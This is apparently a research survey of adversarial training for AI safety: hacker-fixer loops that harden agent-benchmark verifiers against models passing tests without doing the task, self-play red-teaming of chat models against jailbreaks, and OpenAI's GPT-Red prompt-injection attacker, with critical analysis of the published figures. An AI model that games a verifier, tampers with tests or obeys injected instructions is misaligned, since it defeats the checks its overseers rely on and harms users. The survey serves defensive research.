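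The experiments support the choice of optimizer. On one solver, average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.2% without the optimistic updates, to 80.9% without the entropy reward, and to 78.4% without either. These drops would make sense if ordinary gradient steps cause cycling, but there is no measurement of the grader's exploitability during training to show it.

There is also no attack success rate by round. The closest substitute is a single example about rolling a die. After 500 training steps the generator miscounted the odd faces, after 1,000 it misread the rules, and after 3,000 it took a plain average of two probabilities that needed unequal weights. The errors became harder to spot, but one problem is weak evidence of a trend.

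The main results measure how well the grader guides another model, which may sample each step of a solution up to five times. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best previous grader, but weighting their 20 published pairs of scores equally gives 2.3 points. At least one of their averages must be wrong, because one method has a lower average than another despite scoring higher on all five benchmarks. The gain seems real but is probably smaller than they report.

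These tests would miss any weakness that the generator never learned to exploit. The finished grader accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, and Juneja and colleagues think the generator struggled to produce such errors. The rule-based program that decides whether each generated step is wrong accepts only small variations on the correct step, which excludes errors that would require rewriting it. The program can also mark a correct step as wrong, which teaches the grader to reject good work. Making the generator larger helped more than making the grader larger, which suggests that the quality of the attacks was the main limit, as in Go.

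### Programs that check an agent's work

Verifiers for AI agents are often ordinary programs, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Agents can sometimes get a full score by interfering with the tests or satisfying them without doing the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use language models to repair these programs. In each round, a "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task, and a "fixer" model patches the verifier to block the hacker's exploit. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and the loop undoes the patch if the solver fails. The loop ends after ten rounds or once the hacker fails three times.

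Only the verifier's code changes during the loop, and none of the models train. The fixer responds to the latest exploit, so the loop follows alternating best response, the rule that cycles in the three-exploit game. But each patch adds to the existing code, so a new defence doesn't have to replace an old one. The fixers also share patches across tasks that use the same checking code.

The hardening loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the hardened verifiers. Its success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, and from 39% to 17% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents work in a command line. When Zhong and colleagues gave it a list of published exploits to imitate, its success rate on Terminal Bench fell only from 50% to 39%.

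In these tests, the attacker couldn't read the verifier's code, but the hacker in the loop could. Access to the code made a large difference on one KernelBench task, where the hacker twice found an exploit that 49 attempts without access had missed. The KernelBench result also comes from one task, which Zhong and colleagues used to represent the rest because all tasks share the same checking code.

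Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, published in October, let the test attacker read the code as well. They first move the verifier into a separate sandbox and copy over only the files it needs to grade. Then GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, plays hacker and fixer for up to 15 rounds. A patch has to pass three checks before the loop accepts it:

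- A reviewer model confirms that the patch doesn't remove or weaken a real test without replacing it.
- Every saved honest solution to the task still passes.
- A solver that hasn't seen the verifier's code or a reference solution completes the task again.

The table shows the results of Claude Opus 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, attacking 102 Terminal Bench tasks three times each. The last column gives the number of tasks on which all three attacks failed even though Opus 5 could read the verifier's code.

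| Rounds | Attack success, code visible | Attack success, code hidden | Honest solve rate | Tasks with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 99.3% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 0 |
| 0 (sandbox only) | 96.1% | 30.1% | 94.4% | 1 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 18.3% | 92.8% | 16 |
| 5 | 72.9% | 13.1% | 91.8% | 21 |
| 10 | 67.0% | 12.7% | 91.5% | 26 |
| 15 | 63.1% | 12.1% | 91.2% | 29 |

With the code visible, the success rate fell by almost 10 points a round in the first two rounds, then by 1.3, 1.2 and 0.8 points a round between the later checkpoints. Each rate comes from 306 attempts, so the last drop, from 205 successes to 193, could be due to chance, but the fall from round 2 to round 15 is too large for chance to explain.

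The attack success rate is almost flat after round 5 when the code is hidden. A developer who tested only this way would have stopped there and expected attacks to succeed about 13% of the time, but an attacker that could read the code succeeded 73% of the time. The gap was larger on KernelBench. After hardening, Opus 5 never succeeded with the code hidden but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the code.

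The verifiers are also less uniform than the average suggests. After 15 rounds, at least one attack succeeded on 73 of the 102 tasks, and on those tasks 88% of attempts did. So the loop mostly makes some tasks fully resistant, as far as three attempts can show, and leaves the others easy to attack. Across all tasks, the other two attackers succeeded less often, at 49.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 40.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with the code visible.

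Luna's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. The loop normally stops working on a task after three failed attacks in a row, but an attacker with an independent one-in-three chance of success on each attempt fails three times in a row about 30% of the time. Opus 5 is also a better attacker than Luna. In terms of the epsilon lemma, the loop has a large ε₁, and the tests with Opus 5 give a lower bound on it.

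When the hacker was weakened by losing access to the code, the loop stalled almost immediately and many exploits remained. The final attack success rate with the code visible was 91.2%, compared with 96.1% before any repairs. With the code hidden, the rate was 26.8% after two rounds, 24.2% after five and ten, and 25.8% after fifteen.

### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the rounds are necessary. For the one-shot baseline, Luna collected up to 15 successful attacks on the sandboxed verifier in at most 45 attempts, and the fixer then made a single repair. The table gives the results against Opus 5 with the code visible.

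| Method | Attack success | Honest solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| One repair, with validation | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without validation | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Two rounds, with validation | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Fifteen rounds, with validation | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Fifteen rounds, without validation | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The rows with validation give the fairest comparison, and in them two rounds did better than a single repair based on as many as 15 attacks. The attacks in the one-shot pool all target the same verifier, so many may use the same easy weaknesses. Other exploits become attractive only after a patch blocks those weaknesses, as happened with exploit 4 in the three-exploit game.

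In one coding task, the one-shot repair added new tests but still relied on a tool that the submitted code could alter. The iterated loop found this weakness by attacking its own repaired verifier, and fixed it. Opus 5 beat the one-shot verifier in all three attempts and the iterated verifier in none. Zeng and colleagues chose this example, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

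The comparison doesn't hold compute constant. The one-shot method cost about $0.24 per task in model fees, and the full loop cost $1.45. With six times the budget, the one-shot method might have found more exploits, although it would still have attacked the unrepaired verifier.

Skipping validation lowers the attack success rate because a verifier can easily block attacks by rejecting more work of all kinds. In the loop without validation, the honest solve rate had already dropped to 74.8% after two rounds. After 15 rounds, skipping validation had reduced the attack success rate by 5.6 points and the honest solve rate by 20 points. The three-exploit game prevented this tradeoff by limiting how much honest work the verifier could reject.

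The individual checks are harder to evaluate. Removing only the fresh honest solve left the honest solve rate at 91.5%, slightly above the full method, but raised the attack success rate by ten points to 73.2%. It isn't obvious why removing a check on honest work would make a verifier easier to attack. The fresh solves give the fixer more examples of legitimate work, which may lead to better patches, but the difference may also come from variation between runs of the loop. If so, the smaller differences between versions of the method don't mean much.

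The results also depend on GPT-5.6-Sol, a separate model that judges whether an attacker that earned full marks cheated or did the task properly. If it mistakes a subtle exploit for honest work, the measured attack success rate is too low. The number of vulnerable tasks is also uncertain. Both papers on these loops describe an audit in which the same three models found 3,632 successful attacks, but Zhong and colleagues count 13 vulnerable tasks among the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, while Zeng and colleagues count 47. The papers may differ in how they treat tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

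### Comparing the curves

The update rules of the five loops with a language-model verifier or attacker are easier to compare side by side.

| Study | What the verifier responds to | What carries over to the next round | Final attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | All past provers, in equal shares | Only the past provers' solutions | Reported as training steps needed |
| Howe and colleagues | A pool of all past attacks, weighted toward recent and high-loss ones | Weights and pool | Below 5% for the attack used in training |
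| Juneja and colleagues | Current and past generators | Weights and past generators | Not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | The latest exploit, plus patches from other tasks | The patched code | 17% on Terminal Bench, code hidden |
| Zeng and colleagues | The latest exploit | The patched code and honest solutions | 63.1% on Terminal Bench, code visible |

In all five, the attacker works against only the latest verifier, rather than a mixture of saved verifiers as in fictitious play and double oracle. None of the five deploys such a mixture either. The theorems about average strategies therefore don't apply to these results, even where the verifier trains on a pool of past attacks.

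The gap between 5% and 63.1% in the last column mostly reflects different tests. Howe and colleagues' attacker could add only ten tokens in a fixed place, and it used the same method in training and in the main test. Opus 5 could do anything a command line allows, and was stronger than the model that had found the training exploits. The classifiers also did badly when the added tokens moved to the start of the input, so a figure below 5% would poorly predict their performance against an attacker without these limits.

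In the attack-success curves, gains shrink after the first few rounds. The verifier may be close to the best its design allows, or the attacker in the loop may be running out of exploits it can find. The second explanation seems more likely for the repaired programs, since a stronger model still found exploits on most tasks. At the last measured pace of 0.8 points a round, getting from 63.1% to 5% would take more than 70 further rounds, and the pace would probably keep falling. Restarting the loop with a stronger attacker would test directly whether the success rate starts to fall quickly again, but neither paper reports trying this.

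None of the five papers seems to publish a cross-play matrix, though one would take little extra work to produce for programmatic verifiers. Zeng and colleagues already save honest solutions and rerun them against every proposed patch. If they also saved and reran successful exploits, they could fill in the matrix and reject patches that reopen old holes, which only the reviewer model's judgment now guards against. Howe and colleagues keep all their past attacks, so they could also measure how often each old batch fools each later classifier.

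Without such a matrix, the evidence on whether old exploits return is indirect. The best evidence is a test in which Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 5 the same eight published exploit strategies at every checkpoint. Its success rate fell from 18.3% with the sandbox alone to 10.5%, 7.2%, 7.2% and 5.2% after 2, 5, 10 and 15 rounds, so those strategies didn't come back. But the list doesn't include the exploits that the loop itself found and patched. The overall totals don't settle the question either, because they count only how many tasks are closed at each checkpoint and would stay the same if one task reopened while another closed.

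## Training attackers and defenders together in language models

Some researchers train an attacker and a defending chat model at the same time, so that each keeps adapting to the other, instead of hardening the chat model in separate rounds. A separate judge model scores the chat model's replies.

One reason to train attackers and defenders together is that an attacker tends to repeat itself when its opponent never changes. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 54.7% of such an attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. This isn't surprising, because some single strategy is always a best response to a fixed opponent, so the attacker can maximize its reward without using any other.

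Ma and colleagues' gamified red-teaming solver applied policy-space response oracles to language models. Its attackers and defenders hold multi-round conversations, and a Nash solver or fictitious play sets the mixture of saved models. They claim that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium and keeps reducing exploitability, but any exploitability measured for language models is only a lower bound on the true value.

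They also report that the game has the spinning-top shape that Czarnecki and colleagues found in Go. If so, attackers and chat models have less in common with Blotto players than the argument from limited capacity implies. However, the evidence comes from 2023 models and from a population that their own training process produced, which is also a weakness of the StarCraft data.

### What the equilibrium theorems prove

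Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that the defender is safe at any equilibrium of such a game. In their method, Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, one model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. The judge gives each answer a reward, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. In the theorem, the reward is −1 for a harmful answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and a bare refusal counts as safe.

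The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers some prompt harmfully.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward is −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so the pair wasn't an equilibrium.

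Step 2 treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed. If the defender samples its answers, the guarantee covers only their average, so the theorem would allow a defender that answers a prompt harmfully 20% of the time and earns 0.5 otherwise.

*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Let M be the highest reward available for a given prompt. Refusing earns at least 0, so M is at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave an answer worth less than M, it could raise its average reward by replacing it with one that earns M. Every answer it gives must therefore earn M, and since M is at least 0, every answer is safe.

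The two theorems differ only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. For prompts it does send, an ordinary Nash equilibrium already requires an optimal response, so the argument about M applies there. Real users may send prompts that the attacker doesn't, but the defender gets little training on them because in both methods the adversarial prompts come from the current attacker.

Both theorems assume that a safe answer always exists, which is reasonable because the model can refuse. They also assume that the judge rates answers correctly. If the judge rates a harmful answer as safe, the defender is rewarded and the attacker gets nothing for eliciting it. Neither is rewarded for exposing the judge's mistakes, so an equilibrium can contain harmful answers that the judge misses.

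The rewards used in training are also more complicated than those in the theorems. Both methods add a reward for harmlessness to a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If the second reward is larger, a harmful answer to a harmless request earns a positive total and refusing it earns a negative one, so a non-negative total no longer means that an answer is safe. Answers that are both harmless and appropriate still earn the highest total, so the conclusion still holds if the defender can always find one.

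A more serious limitation is that the defender in these theorems can choose its answer to each prompt separately, so stopping one attack never weakens its defense against another. The three-exploit game cycles because its defender does face that trade-off. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may not be able to answer all of them well.

Neither paper proves that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. In their method the two roles share weights and learn in the same step, which resembles the simultaneous gradient play that spirals outward in the xy game. *MAGIC* uses separate networks and freezes one while the other learns, which resembles alternating best response, except that neither network is fully trained before they switch.

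Both methods also include rewards that aren't zero-sum, such as one for following an output format. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as soft versions of fixed constraints, but the theorem then holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely large penalties for breaking them.

### Why the game may not be zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. In their method, AdvGame, first released in December 2025, a judge compares two replies. For a harmful request, it prefers the reply that better steers the user toward safe, related information, which they call a deflection. For a harmless request, it prefers the more helpful reply. If the attacker's goal were simply the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is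 neither a deflection nor a helpful answer. The defender would then get little practice against attacks that matter.

AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. The attacker's goal is to get a helpful answer to a harmful request and a deflection of a harmless one, so gibberish doesn't count as a success.

The strength of this objection depends on how the judge treats gibberish. Self-RedTeam's judge checks whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Gibberish is neither, so the defender gets the full reward for it when the request is harmless. When the request is harmful, gibberish earns the defender a higher reward than a harmful answer would, so a zero-sum attacker still gains more from harmful answers. But the judge doesn't reward replies for making sense, and Liu and colleagues mix in ordinary training examples to maintain conversational quality.

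Without the zero-sum assumption, the convergence theorems that depend on it no longer apply. Paulus and colleagues offer a different result, arguing that the game has exactly one equilibrium if each side is penalized for drifting from its starting model and can set its output probabilities freely. The defender has a single best distribution of replies to each prompt, and given that defender, the attacker has a single best distribution of prompts.

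The argument holds only if the defender's best reply to a prompt is the same whatever the attacker does. The defender sees only the prompt, so if the attacker turned a harmful request and a harmless one into the same prompt, the best reply would depend on how often each request was behind it, which the attacker controls. AdvGame requires rewritten prompts to keep their original meaning, so such overlaps should be rare. The result also doesn't show that training finds the equilibrium.

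### What a learning attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The table gives the attack success rate on three fixed sets of adversarial prompts for the original model, the full method, and versions of the method with one part changed.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
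| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Most of the improvement remained when the attacker learned only the output format. The choice of judge mattered more. With a judge that scored one reply at a time, training rewards looked better but the model did worse on these tests, so the two sides had probably learned to exploit the judge's errors.

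Averaging the weights made the largest difference. In the full method, both sides generate their training examples from a running average of their recent weights, so each trains against a smoothed version of its opponent. This result fits the theory that gradient play goes wrong when each side reacts to the other's latest move. But averaging also smooths out training noise, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

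In *MAGIC*, attack success on WildJailbreak was higher when the attacker learned (19.8%) than when it stayed frozen (12.7%). But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 94.5% for the full method, so a learning attacker may help partly by reducing needless refusals. When Liu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model, self-play lowered attack success on WildJailbreak to 37.2%, from 50.5% with a fixed set of prompts, but made no real difference on DAN.

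All three papers report results for Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, so comparing them gives a rough check on how much the judge affects the numbers. Each cell shows attack success before and after training.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | *MAGIC* | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 25.5% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
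| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

The improvements on the first three tests remain when other groups measure them, but the improvement on DAN does not. The judges may explain this, or the released model that the other two groups tested may be worse than the average of the three runs that Liu and colleagues report.

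Fixed prompts are an easy test, so Paulus and colleagues also attacked the finished model with methods that search for new prompts. Two methods in which a language model keeps revising its prompt succeeded 45.0% and 48.8% of the time against the original Qwen model, and 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against the AdvGame version. The success rate of a gradient search for nonsense text fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. AdvGame was no better than Self-RedTeam at resisting this search, though it trains only on readable attacks.

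The same method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%. Some of the safety gain probably comes from the model refusing more requests in general.

### OpenAI's self-play loop

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger version of this kind of training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, train an attacker mainly to find prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions an AI system should follow, often by hiding in a web page, email or file that the system reads during a task. They used about as much compute as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Each step of the loop works as follows:

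1. The training program picks a task, one of several defenders, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on that defender, sees how it reacts, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything an outsider couldn't change. These earn nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task from the point where the attack appears. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
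5. Both models update.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, made its attacks more varied. In one experiment, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found against one often failed against the others.

This happens because the attacker can test the defender it is facing before it commits to an attack, like an attacker in the three-exploit game that sees which setting the verifier has drawn. Having more opponents wouldn't explain it alone, because a mixture of defenders also has a single best response. Being able to adapt to each defender makes this attacker a harsher test than the opponents in policy-space response oracles, which have to find one strategy that works on average.

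Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It became better against the defender it trained against, worse against others, and more likely to repeat itself. Liu and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. When their attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play.

### Cycling, forgetting and convergence

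In Wallace and colleagues' controlled self-play experiments, the attack success rate against a given defender repeatedly fell when the defender learned to stop the current attack and recovered when the attacker found a new one. They call these dynamics healthy, but the success rate in the three-exploit game also rises and falls this way when the loop is only cycling.

The cross-play results are better evidence. They come from testing attackers from different points in training against defenders from different points, on tasks where the attacker tries to make the defender break a developer's rule. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, so the attacker doesn't seem to have been cycling, at least on this task and over this length of run.

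It is harder to tell whether the defenders forgot anything. Their robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily, which counts against large-scale forgetting. But a saved attacker invents new attacks each time it plays, so only replaying the old attacks would show whether a particular one has started working again. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against OpenAI's older models, where the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often, but this tests new attacks on old defenders.

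*MAGIC* has its own cross-play matrix, based on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early in training, then the defender caught up and further improvement became increasingly hard for the attacker. The paper concludes that the game gradually stabilized and reached an equilibrium. It doesn't seem to test this by training a new attacker against the final defender, but it tries several existing attack methods on the finished 7-billion-weight model. An attack spread over several messages succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% for the original model. The strongest of the other attacks succeeded on 54.7%, down from 75.0%.

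Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap. By the end of training, the defender's replies were harmless almost 100% of the time, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training was strong enough to approach the safe equilibrium. But an attack spread over several messages still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model, down from 88% before training. Their attacker writes only one message, so the defender never trained against this kind of attack. The high harmlessness rate therefore looks more like the result of an attacker that stopped improving than an equilibrium of the game that deployed models face. In terms of the epsilon lemma, the success of attacks from outside training shows that ε₁ is large.

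### GPT-5.6 and the next attacker

GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its production model, GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 and GPT-Red did not train against each other.

Wallace and colleagues held out the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, several whole datasets, and all agentic software development tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every group, and 89% in the best. Selecting the strongest attacks makes this a hard test, and grading errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of the sets. Still, close to half of the attacks in the worst group may have worked.

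In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked each model directly in scenarios from a 2025 public competition and could try out attacks before submitting one. Its success rate fell with every new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test left out further protections in OpenAI's deployed products, so an equally skilled attacker would succeed less often against those products. But the rate is an average over attempts, and an attacker with 20 independent tries at 4% each would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

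The model also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, once the researchers corrected one grading error. Those attacks were static, and their authors had never seen GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues don't seem to report training a new attacker against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt to the model within an attempt, but its weights had been trained only against earlier defenders. A newly trained attacker might do better, since one did far better against the hardened Go program than any of the saved attackers did.

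OpenAI's earlier models are a closer comparison. OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, but GPT-Red reliably found attacks that worked on all of those models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would therefore probably succeed more than 4% of the time, though it's hard to say how much more.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, which trained both the attacker and the defender, chose the tests and decided how to grade them. The figures mostly concern prompt injection, because GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on getting models to give harmful advice. The results on smaller models suggest that attacks over several messages are the most important of these to test, since such attacks succeeded far more often than single prompts against both Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC*.
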